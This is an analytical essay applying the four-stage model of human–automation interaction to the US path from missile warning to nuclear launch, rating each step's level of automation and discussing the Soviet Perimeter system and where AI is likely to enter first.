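# Applying the four-stage model of automation to decisions to use nuclear weapons

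## The four-stage model and the path from warning to launch

The four-stage model of automation describes how people and machines divide the work in a technical system. It comes from human factors, the field that studies how people operate machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided this work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. A designer can automate each stage independently, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system may be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another.

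The route from a missile warning to a nuclear launch has the same four stages. Satellites and radars collect data, warning centres interpret it, a national leader chooses a response and crews carry it out. Read literally, the best-known public commitment on AI and nuclear weapons covers only the leader's choice. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) reports that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement leaves open how much of the sensing and interpreting a machine may do, and the four-stage model is most useful for examining that question. The United States is the natural example because its procedures are the best documented of any nuclear state.

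### Four stages and ten levels

Automation here means that a device independently does something a person used to do. The definition comes from *Automation*, a chapter of the design standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration published in 2003.

A modern car has some automation at each of the four stages. Information acquisition is sensing and registering raw data, as when a reversing camera shows the road behind on the dashboard. Information analysis is drawing inferences from data. Navigation software does this when it calculates an arrival time from position, speed and traffic reports. Decision selection is choosing among courses of action, as when the same software picks a route. Action implementation is carrying out a choice, whether a person or a machine made it. With cruise control, the driver chooses the speed and the machine works the throttle. A driver can hand over any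 one of these stages and keep the rest.

The model is based on a simplified account of human thought, in which a person perceives, interprets, decides and responds. Parasuraman and colleagues recognized that in real thinking these steps overlap and people return to earlier ones, but they defended the simplification as useful for design. Here, "upstream" refers to the acquisition and analysis stages, and "downstream" to selection and implementation.

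For nuclear weapons, the most important distinction in the model is between analysis and selection. A navigation program's estimated arrival time is either right or wrong, but the best route depends partly on how much the driver minds tolls. Software that selects an option therefore has some assumption about which outcomes are better built into it, even if nobody wrote it down. In practice, analysis also involves value judgements, because any alarm needs a threshold, and setting the threshold means trading missed events against false alarms.

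For the degree of automation within a stage, Parasuraman and colleagues took over a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. In the wording that became standard after 2000, the levels come to this:

1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
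2. The computer sets out all the available options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
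10. The computer chooses and acts with no reference to the person.

Two of the steps are bigger than the even numbering implies. At level 5 the machine carries out the action as well as advising on it, whereas at level 4 it only advises. The next step changes what happens if the operator does nothing. At level 5 the machine doesn't act, but at level 6 it goes ahead, even if the operator is confused, absent or still reading.

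The ten-level scale from 1978 describes decisions and fits sensing badly, because infrared satellites and radars don't recommend actions that a person could veto. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a different progression for acquisition. At the low end, a machine points the sensor. At higher levels, it sorts incoming data or highlights some of them while leaving the rest on view. Higher still, it filters the data, so the operator sees only what passes the filter. Analysis has its own progression, from extending a trend line into the future to merging many variables into a single value. In both progressions, more automation means that people never see more of the material, which the ten levels don't measure. Anyone who rates a warning system on the 1978 scale alone will tend to find it harmless, because the system doesn't choose an action.

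### How a designer should pick the level

Parasuraman and colleagues treat choosing levels of automation as an iterative process. The designer identifies the stages involved, picks a provisional level for each, works out how that level would affect the people who run the system, and revises it. The designer then turns to other considerations and revises the level again. Human performance is considered first because automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it, and can add new demands for coordination.

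"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" considers four effects on people. Mental workload ought to fall, and it often does when a machine organizes scattered data into one display, but automation that is awkward to set up or query can add work at the busiest moment. Situation awareness may suffer, since people keep track of changes less well when someone or something else makes them. Complacency is the failure to monitor a machine that is nearly always right, and it is worst when the operator has several other jobs to do. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine does not flag. The last effect is loss of skill. People who no longer do a task by hand get worse at it, which becomes apparent to them when the machine fails. The FAA standard has rules that address much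 the same problems. It permits automating a function only where system performance improves without reducing human involvement or awareness, and it forbids relying on automation so heavily that users can no longer recover from an emergency.

Reliability and the cost of a wrong outcome come second. Risk, in this literature, is the cost of an error multiplied by its probability:

$$\text{risk} = \text{cost of the error} \times \text{probability of the error}$$

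Engineers can roughly estimate both terms for most machines. For a nuclear warning system, the cost of an error could be as high as the destruction of several countries, and the probability is hard to estimate, though the difficulty differs between the upstream stages. Satellites often see rockets in tests and space launches, so their operators can measure how well they detect a launch. Operators can also check how often the analysis has raised a false alarm, but they can't measure how often it would miss a real attack, because nobody has ever observed a large missile attack on a nuclear power.

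Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens use air traffic control as their worked example. They accept high levels of automation for acquiring and analyzing information if the system is shown to be reliable. For decision selection, they accept high levels only when the risk is low. Otherwise, the computer should do no more than recommend an option to the controller, which is level 4. They also recommend that if a designer automates a risky decision beyond level 4, a person should still perform part of the action, because this gives the person a last chance to notice that it is a mistake.

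An exception applies when a person cannot respond in time. If instruments detect certain serious faults in a nuclear power reactor, control rods drop into the core and shut it down without waiting for an operator. Parasuraman and colleagues think this is justified. Similarly, under the FAA standard, users should always be able to override the automation unless there is too little time for them to make a decision.

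The exception should not extend to missile attacks, even though the time to respond is extremely short. The general advice should still apply, because a wrong response would do extreme harm. Dropping the control rods puts a reactor into its safe state, and a needless shutdown means losing some electricity. A launch is unsafe, and no one can undo it. Shortage of time supports automatic action only where people could live with that action if it turned out to be wrong.

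The general advice that remains matches what the US military says it wants, which is extensive automation of the earlier stages, with humans making the decision. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernizing data collection and decision support, but that humans would still make the final decision (reported in Saltini, Mishra and Reiner 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*). Whether the advice of 2000 supports this design depends on the condition about reliability and on what the people who receive the information can still do with it.

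### The US path in one pass

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, facilities and equipment through which a national leader receives warning, decides and directs nuclear forces. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter in the U.S. Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, lists five functions of NC3: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. These administrative headings do not match the four stages. Situation monitoring covers both acquisition and analysis, and force management includes training and maintenance.

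The abbreviation covers more than 250 components by Cortino and Murphy's count, which the armed services added piece by piece from the 1950s onwards. All of them serve a requirement that officials call "always/never". A launch that the president orders must always be possible, even after an attack has wrecked part of the network, and a launch that the president has not ordered must never happen. Faster and more automatic links help keep an ordered launch possible, while additional checks help prevent an unordered one but take time.

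Preparation of the options for a nuclear launch begins years before any warning. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes how presidential guidance passes through the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to military planners, who match weapons to targets while lawyers review the results. The prepared strikes go into a "Black Book" that stays near the president at all times, and planners keep revising them as targets appear and disappear. By the time a president has to choose, other people have already done much of the work of narrowing the options.

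Warning starts with the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which detect the heat of rocket engines soon after liftoff and send the data to ground stations for processing. The ground stations send the results to Strategic Command in Omaha, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organization in Colorado Springs.

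The Department of Defense divides what happens next into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Correlation centres merge sensor data with intelligence about potentially hostile events. Warning staff watch automated displays and check them by speaking to the sensor sites. Assessment is a judgement of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The commander of NORAD makes this judgement for North America, weighing the sensor information and deciding whether it is valid. This work produces an attack characterization and a confidence assessment. The characterization covers whether the event is an attack, where it came from, how many missiles of what type it involves, and what they are heading for. The confidence assessment is the command's rating of how confident it is that the attack is real.

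The main safeguard against a false reading is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radars. Sunlight glinting off clouds might cause a false reading in an infrared sensor but would not produce a radar track, so agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than a second infrared reading. Strategic Command has written the practice into its procedures. The Nautilus Institute, a research organization, describes an internal instruction that uses it to set the threat level of a possible missile event seen from space.

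It is less clear how binding the practice is. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Knight-Boyle's account is looser. The five large early-warning radars, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, would detect intercontinental missiles roughly ten minutes into flight, depending on where they came from. The president could hear of a possible attack within minutes of launch and could order a response before the radars detected anything. The department writes that two sources help to clarify the situation and make the assessment as credible as possible, which supports the looser account. The safest reading is that the second sensor raises the confidence rating, and that no mechanism stops a president from acting without it. The second sensor is also independent only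 in its sensing, so if the same program merges both data streams, a fault in that program can corrupt both.

If the warning teams are confident enough, officers convene an emergency conference by telephone or secure link. In the 1970s this was called a threat assessment conference. General C. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle in an interview that the process brings in increasingly senior people until, if necessary, it reaches the president. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would probably skip the intermediate steps. Once a launch order is a real prospect, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference, and the duty officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre manages it.

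The president's briefing is supposed to cover the chances of achieving military and national objectives with nuclear weapons, and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications of using them. There would probably not be time for all of this, because the experts Knight-Boyle cites say the president would have less than ten minutes to consider and decide. The head of Strategic Command would probably present the options. The president can choose one from the Black Book, ask planners to prepare a new one if it is small enough to finish in time, or wait to see whether any weapons land. No law requires the president to consult anyone or obtain anyone's agreement.

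To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the biscuit, which only proves the speaker's identity. The command centre then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, a string of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Sending it takes around a minute. Crews compare the codes with sealed ones from a safe. A squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys, so six officers could refuse without stopping the launch. These missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, while submarine-launched missiles need about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind in flight.

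The haste comes from the strategy of launch on warning, which means launching nuclear forces after an attack is detected and before its warheads arrive. The strategy is meant for missiles in fixed silos, which an attacker can destroy if they are not launched in time. US planners wanted speed even before they had missiles in silos. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, traces how they came to give lasting priority to hitting Soviet nuclear forces as soon as warning arrived. The first integrated US war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, already included options to strike pre-emptively if there were signs of a coming attack, as well as options to retaliate.

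A president could also raise the possibility of a launch without a warning of attack, for instance during a regional war. The officers on the call would then have time to ask why, and Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would have done so. Such questions are a form of human control, but a president facing an incoming attack would get few of them. The warning path challenges the model because it is where people depend most on information from machines and have the least time to question it.

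One question in applying the model to that path is where machines enter first. Saltini and colleagues expect AI mainly in warning and decision support, and note that ordinary software already does some of that work, including analysing sensor data to characterize threats. If they are right, automation is advancing through the stages that the 2024 pledge does not mention.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, doubts that people necessarily keep control if only choosing and acting are left to them. A retired US Air Force general, he fears that AI will give leaders false confidence in their information, and that they may not even know AI helped produce it. A president might choose freely from the Black Book based on a confidence rating that no one on the call can test. It is not obvious that the president would then control the outcome, even though the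 decision would legally be entirely the president's and selection would rate as a low level of automation in the four-stage model, with a person at every key.

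## Assigning each step to a stage and rating its automation

To apply the four-stage model to the US warning path, an analyst breaks the path into steps, assigns each step to a stage, and rates how much of it a machine does. Official descriptions of nuclear command are a sensible place to start, but the analyst will have to split some of their headings to fit the model. Officials wrote these descriptions to organize military work, not to separate what people do from what machines do.

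### From official categories to stages

Shanahan gives the doctrinal definitions of the five functions of nuclear command. Force management covers assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces. Most of it lies outside the model because it goes on whether or not there is a warning, though it produces data on which forces are ready. Planning, which means developing and changing plans for using the weapons, belongs to decision selection because planners settle much of what a president can later choose.

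Situation monitoring has to be split between two stages, since collecting information on forces, possible targets and world events is acquisition and assessing it is analysis. Decision-making also spans two stages, despite its name. Doctrine defines it as assessment, review and consultation about using nuclear weapons, some of which is further analysis and the rest selection. Force direction fits the model best because it means implementing decisions to use, terminate, destroy or disable the weapons, which is action implementation.

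Officials have also changed the list. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon statement of nuclear policy, named five other functions. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, reproduces them. The first covers detecting an attack, warning of it and characterizing it. The others are planning, holding the conferences at which leaders decide, receiving the president's orders, and supporting the people who manage and direct the forces. The newer list helps by giving warning its own heading, but that heading also includes both detection and characterization. An analyst who rated the heading as a whole would miss the distinction between acquiring data and interpreting them.

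Chambers and colleagues sort these functions into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and evaluating courses of action, and directing the force. They argue that officials would go back and forth between the first two phases, changing the options as they understood more, and they reject the usual picture in which each phase finishes before the next begins. The four stages are kinds of work, so they can also recur. A president might already be looking at strike options when the radars produce their first data, and acquisition would then start again in the middle of selection.

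The most detailed public source on warning is Strategic Command's Instruction 534-16, the internal document that sets out the use of dual phenomenology. The command issued it in September 2011 and released a redacted copy in 2018. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes it at length and cautions that a later instruction may have superseded it and that newer equipment may have replaced much of what it describes. The instruction is therefore better evidence of how the command divides up the work than of what any particular machine does today.

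The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection is identifying an event, such as a missile launch, against the known satellites and background noise, including aurora and solar glare. It is mostly acquisition but includes a little analysis, because concluding that a hot spot is a rocket and not a reflection is an inference. Discrimination is entirely analysis, because software or an operator uses properties such as the missile's location and direction to separate events that threaten US interests from events that don't.

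Notification, which means sending the results to command centres by computer link or by voice, is harder to place because its stage depends on the task under study. If the task is to issue a warning, notification is action implementation, since sending the message completes the warning crew's job. In a study of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, the same message is incoming data that carries the results of analysis to the people who select a response. An analyst has to fix the task before placing any step, because almost every job in a large organization ends with an action that becomes somebody else's information.

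Strategic Command also acknowledges that performance in each of the three warning roles is tied to the rate of anomalous reports. Staff can adjust this relationship but cannot eliminate the potential for anomalous reports. Whoever makes the adjustment takes part in every later warning, even when away from the console.

### The steps and their minutes

Several of Knight-Boyle's times come from a launch-on-warning timeline that Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, prepared in 2019 for Global Zero, a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. An earlier article, Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, adds detail on some of the later steps. A missile from the far side of the planet takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a closer submarine takes about 15. In some high-threat situations, the head of Strategic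 Command might have to brief the president in as little as 30 seconds, and the president might then have six minutes or less to decide. Checking the president's identity code takes a few seconds.

Estimates for the next steps differ slightly. Blair's article allows a couple of minutes for formatting and sending the order, while the Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes him as saying that the war room would execute it in "a minute or so". Minuteman crews, who control the land-based missiles, need a little over a minute to complete their checklist. Blair estimates that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

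The estimates of the president's own time differ much more. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves the president with two or three minutes at best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organization that works on nuclear risks, gives a maximum of twelve. A simple inequality shows how such different figures can be compatible with the same missile flight:

$$t_{\text{assessment}} + t_{\text{president}} + t_{\text{order to launch}} \le t_{\text{flight}}$$

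If a missile's flight takes 30 minutes and launching takes five minutes after the order, 25 minutes remain for the assessment and the president's decision. An assessment that takes 13 minutes, including the conference and briefing, leaves the president 12 minutes, while one that takes 22 leaves three. With a 15-minute flight, only ten minutes remain for both steps. Because the president has only the time left after the earlier stages, the launch deadline becomes a reason to speed up analysis.

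The table below lists the steps in rough order. Most of the times come from Knight-Boyle and Blair, and the ratings are judgements. The ten-level scale from 1978 doesn't suit sensing and analysis well, so the upstream steps are rated low, medium or high instead. "Low" means that people work directly from the data. "Medium" means that a machine sorts or highlights data without hiding any of it, and "high" means that people mostly see what the machine has filtered or combined. The downstream steps are rated on the ten-level scale. For action implementation, level 5 means that a machine does the work, but only after a person starts it.

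| Step | Time | Stage | Who acts | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing strike options | Long before any warning | Selection, in advance | Planners, lawyers and senior officials | People approve the options; software's share is not public |
| Infrared detection | Almost immediately after launch | Acquisition, with some analysis | Satellites and ground stations | High |
| Correlating sensor messages | As messages arrive | Analysis | Software at correlation centres | High |
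| Discriminating threats from other events | First minutes | Analysis | Software and warning crews | Medium to high |
| Releasing a warning message | First minutes | Implementation, if the task is to warn | Operator at a warning site | Level 5 |
| Confidence assessment | First minutes, then revised | Analysis, tied to a selection | Warning teams and their commanders | Low to medium |
| Radar confirmation | About 10 minutes after launch | Acquisition and analysis | Radar software and operators | High |
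| Briefing the president on options | As little as 30 seconds | Selection | Head of Strategic Command | Between levels 1 and 4, depending on the software |
| Choosing a response | Estimates from 2 to 12 minutes | Selection | President | Level 1 |
| Composing and sending the order | 1 to 2 minutes | Implementation | Pentagon command centre | Level 5 |
| Launching land-based missiles | 1 to 2 minutes after the order arrives | Implementation | Crews of two officers | Level 5 |
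| Launching submarine missiles | 12 to 15 minutes | Implementation | Submarine officers | Level 5 |
| Missile flight | About 30 minutes for the longest flights | Implementation | Guidance system | Level 10 |

The last row covers the period after launch, when a missile's guidance system does everything without human input. Even a path with people at every earlier step therefore ends in full automation, which makes the checks before launch more important.

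The single number for the level of automation in the submarine row does not show a further human check. Launching reportedly requires four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. Blair writes that if the order came without any earlier increase in alert, the submarine would surface to confirm that the order was valid.

### Automation that predates machine learning

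Most of the high ratings in the table describe old technology. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that militaries have used rule-based software in nuclear operations for decades, and that many countries have automated parts of early warning, command and missile targeting. Experts write such software as a set of if-then rules. It is often more reliable than people in predictable settings, but it can only follow its rules, so it tends to do badly in situations the experts didn't foresee.

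Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes how far missile warning had been automated by then. When a sensor detected a missile launch, it automatically sent the data to the NORAD complex inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The radars on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts identified the type of object they were tracking and calculated when it had been launched and where and when it would land. The radar operator then added a rating of their confidence in the report. Within the analysis stage, then, software described the attack and a person judged whether to believe the description.

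That arrangement is a good reason to rate the warning centre's two outputs, the impact point and the confidence level, separately. A computer can calculate the impact point from the missile's measured path and the laws of motion, faster and more accurately than a person can. Confidence depends on such things as the radar's recent behaviour, what other sensors show, and whether an attack makes sense at the moment. A combined rating of "medium" for analysis would misdescribe both outputs, because it would average a nearly automatic calculation with a mostly human judgement.

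More recent equipment automates the first part further. Saltini and colleagues describe software that classifies an alert and passes it upwards when the data cross a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. They infer some of their account from open sources because much of the system is secret. The rule is simple, but choosing the threshold is difficult, and people do that long before the event.

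Correlation includes automation that operators may never notice. The warning network sends the same report over more than one route, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. If both copies were counted, one missile could look like two. Hayes explains that software therefore recognizes the second copy and removes it before processing. This is a high level of automation by the test used for upstream steps, because the discarded message never reaches a person.

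Deleting duplicates is hard to object to, and no human could do it quickly enough, but the software can make mistakes when it determines whether two messages describe the same event. It could keep a duplicate, which might pass for corroboration, or delete a real second report and so remove evidence of another missile. Strategic Command evidently takes this kind of error seriously. For theatre warning units, which cover regional missile threats, the instruction classes the release of one missile under two track numbers as a reporting error and requires the unit to cancel one of the messages at once.

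Engineers also automated the checking of messages in transit. In 1980 a faulty chip put false attack signals on displays at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, then the headquarters for bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD afterwards added a cyclic redundancy check to its software. The sending computer calculates a short number from the message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the two numbers differ, the message was corrupted on the way.

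This check works well against a bad chip in the communications equipment. It would not have helped in 1979, when someone loaded a test program into the live system and NORAD's computers produced a false warning, because those messages could have arrived exactly as sent. NORAD dealt with that problem by building a separate site for tests. The distinction matters for rating reliability because a machine can be excellent at confirming that a message is intact but unable to check whether it is true.

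Retargeting, near the end of the process, is automatic once a crew begins it. In peacetime the land-based missiles are aimed at the open ocean. Knight-Boyle writes that after authenticating an order, the crew enters the number of the strike plan into the launch computers, which assign the plan's targets to the missiles. The crew has no part in choosing the targets, so this step belongs to the implementation stage. It rates at level 5 because the computers assign no targets until the crew enters the number.

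The Pentagon's command centre has similar help. Saltini and colleagues describe pre-programmed systems that compose an authenticated launch message once a person has made the decision. This software saves time and probably prevents mistakes in copying out codes. It also means that launch crews authenticate the command centre rather than the president. According to Blair, the Pentagon war room and alternate command centres hold all the codes in the launch order, and crews who find a match assume that the order began with the president. Their check protects against a forged message from outside, but they can't learn from it why the president gave the order or whether the warning behind it was sound.

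The rating for selection is the least certain in the table. Saltini and colleagues mention decision-assistance software that presents options and their consequences to leaders, and elsewhere they write that such systems "suggest options". Laying out every option is level 2 and recommending one is level 4, so a small change in what the software displays could move the briefing by two levels without anyone deciding to automate it. Chambers and colleagues found in 2019 that, in the most urgent cases, officials would probably describe the situation to the president by voice or video call, and that the military was only starting to develop a visual decision aid. Newer machine-learning programmes may change this, but the older evidence supports a low rating for selection.

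### Pressing the button twice

Theatre warning units send out reports of missile launches. In peacetime, the instruction requires them to use "two-action release", which means that one operator must take two separate actions to send a message, such as pressing the release button twice. During a crisis or war, the site commander may allow a single action. Hayes points out that two-action release is different from the two-person rule, under which two people must act.

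Suppose the computer has processed the satellite data and prepared a message. The operator looks at it and presses the button twice, and the computer sends it. If the task is to issue a warning, pressing the button is the approval and sending the message is the action, so the automation is at about level 5. The computer has done nearly all the work, but it will not send the message without the operator's approval. At level 6, the computer would send the message after a countdown unless the operator stopped it.

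Now suppose the site commander allows a single press of the button. The computer still waits for approval, and no message goes out if the operator is absent or undecided, so the level of automation remains 5. But the check is weaker, because an accidental touch is now enough to send a warning.

How much weaker depends on the kind of error. Let *s* be the chance that an operator presses the button by accident, and *m* the chance that the operator sincerely but wrongly believes a false report. If both are small and accidental presses are independent of each other, the chance of releasing a false report is roughly

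$$P_{\text{one press}} \approx s + m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{two presses}} \approx s^2 + m$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 1 in 1,000 and *m* is 1 in 100. Requiring one press gives a false release about 1.1% of the time, and requiring two reduces this to about 1.0%. The second press almost eliminates accidental releases, but it doesn't prevent those caused by mistaken belief, because an operator who believes the report will press the button again. If the two probabilities were reversed, the second press would prevent most false releases. According to the instruction, the rule is meant to reduce inadvertent releases, which a second press can do.

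There is an argument for dropping the second press in wartime. Regional missiles arrive quickly, and commanders in the field accept more false reports in return for faster warning. The instruction also counts it as a "mission failure" if an operator does not release a report of a real missile that meets the criteria. But a second press can hardly take more than a second or two, and operators are more likely to slip when they are tired and handling many launches at once, which is when the commander may remove the peacetime rule. Hayes's account gives no measurement of the time saved, so it is hard to tell whether the exception is worth having.

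A wrong warning message can be corrected. The unit has to send a cancellation immediately and call a voice conference to report it, and if a fault is generating false reports, the unit can shut down its outgoing links. These options make level 5 much easier to accept for a warning message than for a missile launch, where approval is final. Beside the level number, an analyst should therefore record how many separate acts the step needs, how many people perform them, whether those people have independent information, and how long they have to reverse a mistake.

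### Steps that fit more than one stage

A confidence assessment formally belongs to the analysis stage because it is a judgement about evidence. Chambers and colleagues describe analysts who evaluate the possible scope of the attack and consider the international situation, so the same sensor data might receive a higher rating during a war than in peacetime. But the assessment is hard to classify as analysis alone, because a high enough rating brings more senior people into the process. A commander who reports high confidence knows this and can hardly avoid thinking about what will follow.

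One solution is to divide the step. Judging the evidence is analysis, while the rule that a certain rating calls for a certain response is a selection that the people who wrote the procedures made in advance. This division keeps the model usable and explains the mixed entry in the table. The problem partly remains, because a commander who dislikes the prescribed response can avoid it by skewing the rating. A computer that produced the rating would have no such discretion unless a designer had included it.

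Prepared strike options raise the opposite difficulty, because they look like information to a president but are the result of earlier selection. The Black Book was once a heavy set of war plans. After President Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision, staff reduced it to a simpler set of options, which a former military aide to President Clinton compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. Cutting a long list down to a few options is level 3 when a computer does it. Here people did it on paper, so the step gets no automation rating, even though the president still chooses from a list that someone else has shortened.

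Options chosen in advance can also go out of date in ways a tired reader would miss. The National Security Archive records a 1979 objection by William Odom, then military assistant to Carter's national security adviser. Odom complained that the war plan's option for launching under attack would target empty Soviet silos. The planners had selected those targets in advance, and a Soviet launch would make them pointless. A president who chose the option in a hurry would have accepted the planners' assumption that the silos were still worth hitting, unless someone on the call pointed out the problem.

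The president can still ask for an option that wasn't prepared in advance. Knight-Boyle reports that lawyers and planning teams would review even a strike that Strategic Command designed during a crisis, though more quickly than usual. Designing and reviewing a new strike takes time, so the prepared options matter most when the warning is shortest. The table should probably give the prepared options their own row, before the warning begins, and mark them as selection. Putting them in the president's row would credit one person with choices that many people made.

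Procedures cause a similar problem even without a computer. Blair describes the response to an apparent attack as a script that people at every level follow from checklists, with a strong expectation that the president will authorize a launch. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who thought the system drove the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". If this is right, the human steps are more automatic than their ratings suggest, because the ten levels measure only what a computer does, and a step that a person performs from a script is rated fully manual.

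Chambers and colleagues disagree with much of this picture. They write that a decision to use nuclear weapons is possible but not the default, and that a president can always decline. By 2019, officials had made the conference scripts more conversational, and exercises focused less on a massive attack on the United States. Their evidence is more recent than Butler's experience, but it mostly concerns how the process should work. Blair wrote only a year earlier that exercises still put the president under heavy pressure to decide quickly. We cannot tell from either account what a president would do in a real attack. It is sensible to keep the president's rating at level 1 and record the script separately, as a constraint that comes from people.

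### Perimeter

The best-known case of automation in the later stages is Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on a launch order after the leadership was dead. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Soviet leaders worried that an American first strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so their engineers built the system, which entered service in 1985. It is better known in the West as the Dead Hand.

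Most accounts agree on the main steps. The leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes of light, ground shocks and radiation, while other equipment checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, Perimeter could launch command rockets. These carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, and as they flew across the country they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, the signal from a command rocket launched a long-range missile from another site.

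Insiders disagree about what came between the sensors and the command rockets. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had worked on the system, said that a few duty officers in a deep bunker had to make the final decision. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the same forces, told American interviewers in the early 1990s that the combined sensor signals would trigger the launch automatically. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told the same group of researchers that his colleagues had designed a fully automatic version but that the military leadership had rejected it. All three accounts were given after the fact, and some may describe different designs or stages of development.

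In the four-stage model, the accounts differ only over selection. In all of them, acquisition was automatic, as was analysis, which followed a short set of if-then rules. The command rockets made implementation automatic across much of the missile force. If Yarynich was right, selection was at about level 5, because the rockets would stay on the ground unless the officers acted. If Korobushin was right, it was at level 10 once the leaders had switched the system on. Switching it on would then have been a selection made in advance, rather like a strike option in the Black Book, but with nobody left to decide whether to use it.

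Yarynich's version is better supported, since he worked on the system directly and Surikov's story of a rejected design is consistent with it. Even so, level 5 may sound more reassuring than it should, because the officers in the bunker would have had the machine's indication that the country was under nuclear attack, no working link to their superiors, and very little means of checking the indication.

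The Soviet motive fits the argument by Horowitz and colleagues that automation becomes more attractive to a state as it grows less sure that it could retaliate after a first strike. Yarynich thought that automating retaliation could relieve pressure on the earlier steps, because a leader who trusted Perimeter would not have to launch on an uncertain warning and could wait to see whether any warheads landed. This argument has some force, but it depends on the leader trusting the system and on the system never mistaking an accident and a communications failure for a war. Perimeter also offered little deterrence while the Soviet Union kept it secret. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that the system was still on duty, but Russia has not disclosed how much of the decision it now leaves to people.

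## Working out which stages AI enters first

The Soviet engineers who built Perimeter automated the end of the path to a launch, but most specialists expect AI to enter first at the beginning, in sensing and analysis. A forecaster can check that expectation by asking five questions about each stage. How much data does the stage handle? Do machines already do most of the work? Are there real examples to train and test software on? How serious would an error be? Has the state promised to keep AI out?

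AI here mostly means machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that experts wrote. A forecaster would learn nothing new from finding the older, rule-based software in missile warning.

### Five tests

Militaries have the most to gain from AI where data arrive faster than people can read them. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) quotes General Cotton on the "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor" at Strategic Command. A launch order and the president's prepared options are short by comparison. Some parts of the later stages also involve a lot of data, because planners need to know the state of targets and weapons, and the communications network has to find a working route for the order.

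Existing automation makes AI easier to add because the data are already digital, crews are used to reading a computer's output, and engineers can replace one program without redesigning everyone's job. But it also weakens the case for change, because an engineer can read the rules in an old program and work out what it will do, which is much harder with a model that learned from examples. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that security planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

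Machine learning needs examples twice, first to train the software and then to test it. Suppose a program makes no mistakes on *n* independent test cases. A tester can then be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If software correctly recognized all of 300 recorded launches, the result would support an error rate below 1%. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 launches without an error. There are enough recorded missile tests and space launches to put a useful limit on how often software fails to recognize a single rocket, but there are no recorded large attacks on a nuclear power from which to calculate a similar limit. Developers can simulate such attacks, but those tests measure how well the software handles an attack as the developers imagine it.

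A Soviet program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. Its biased output contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

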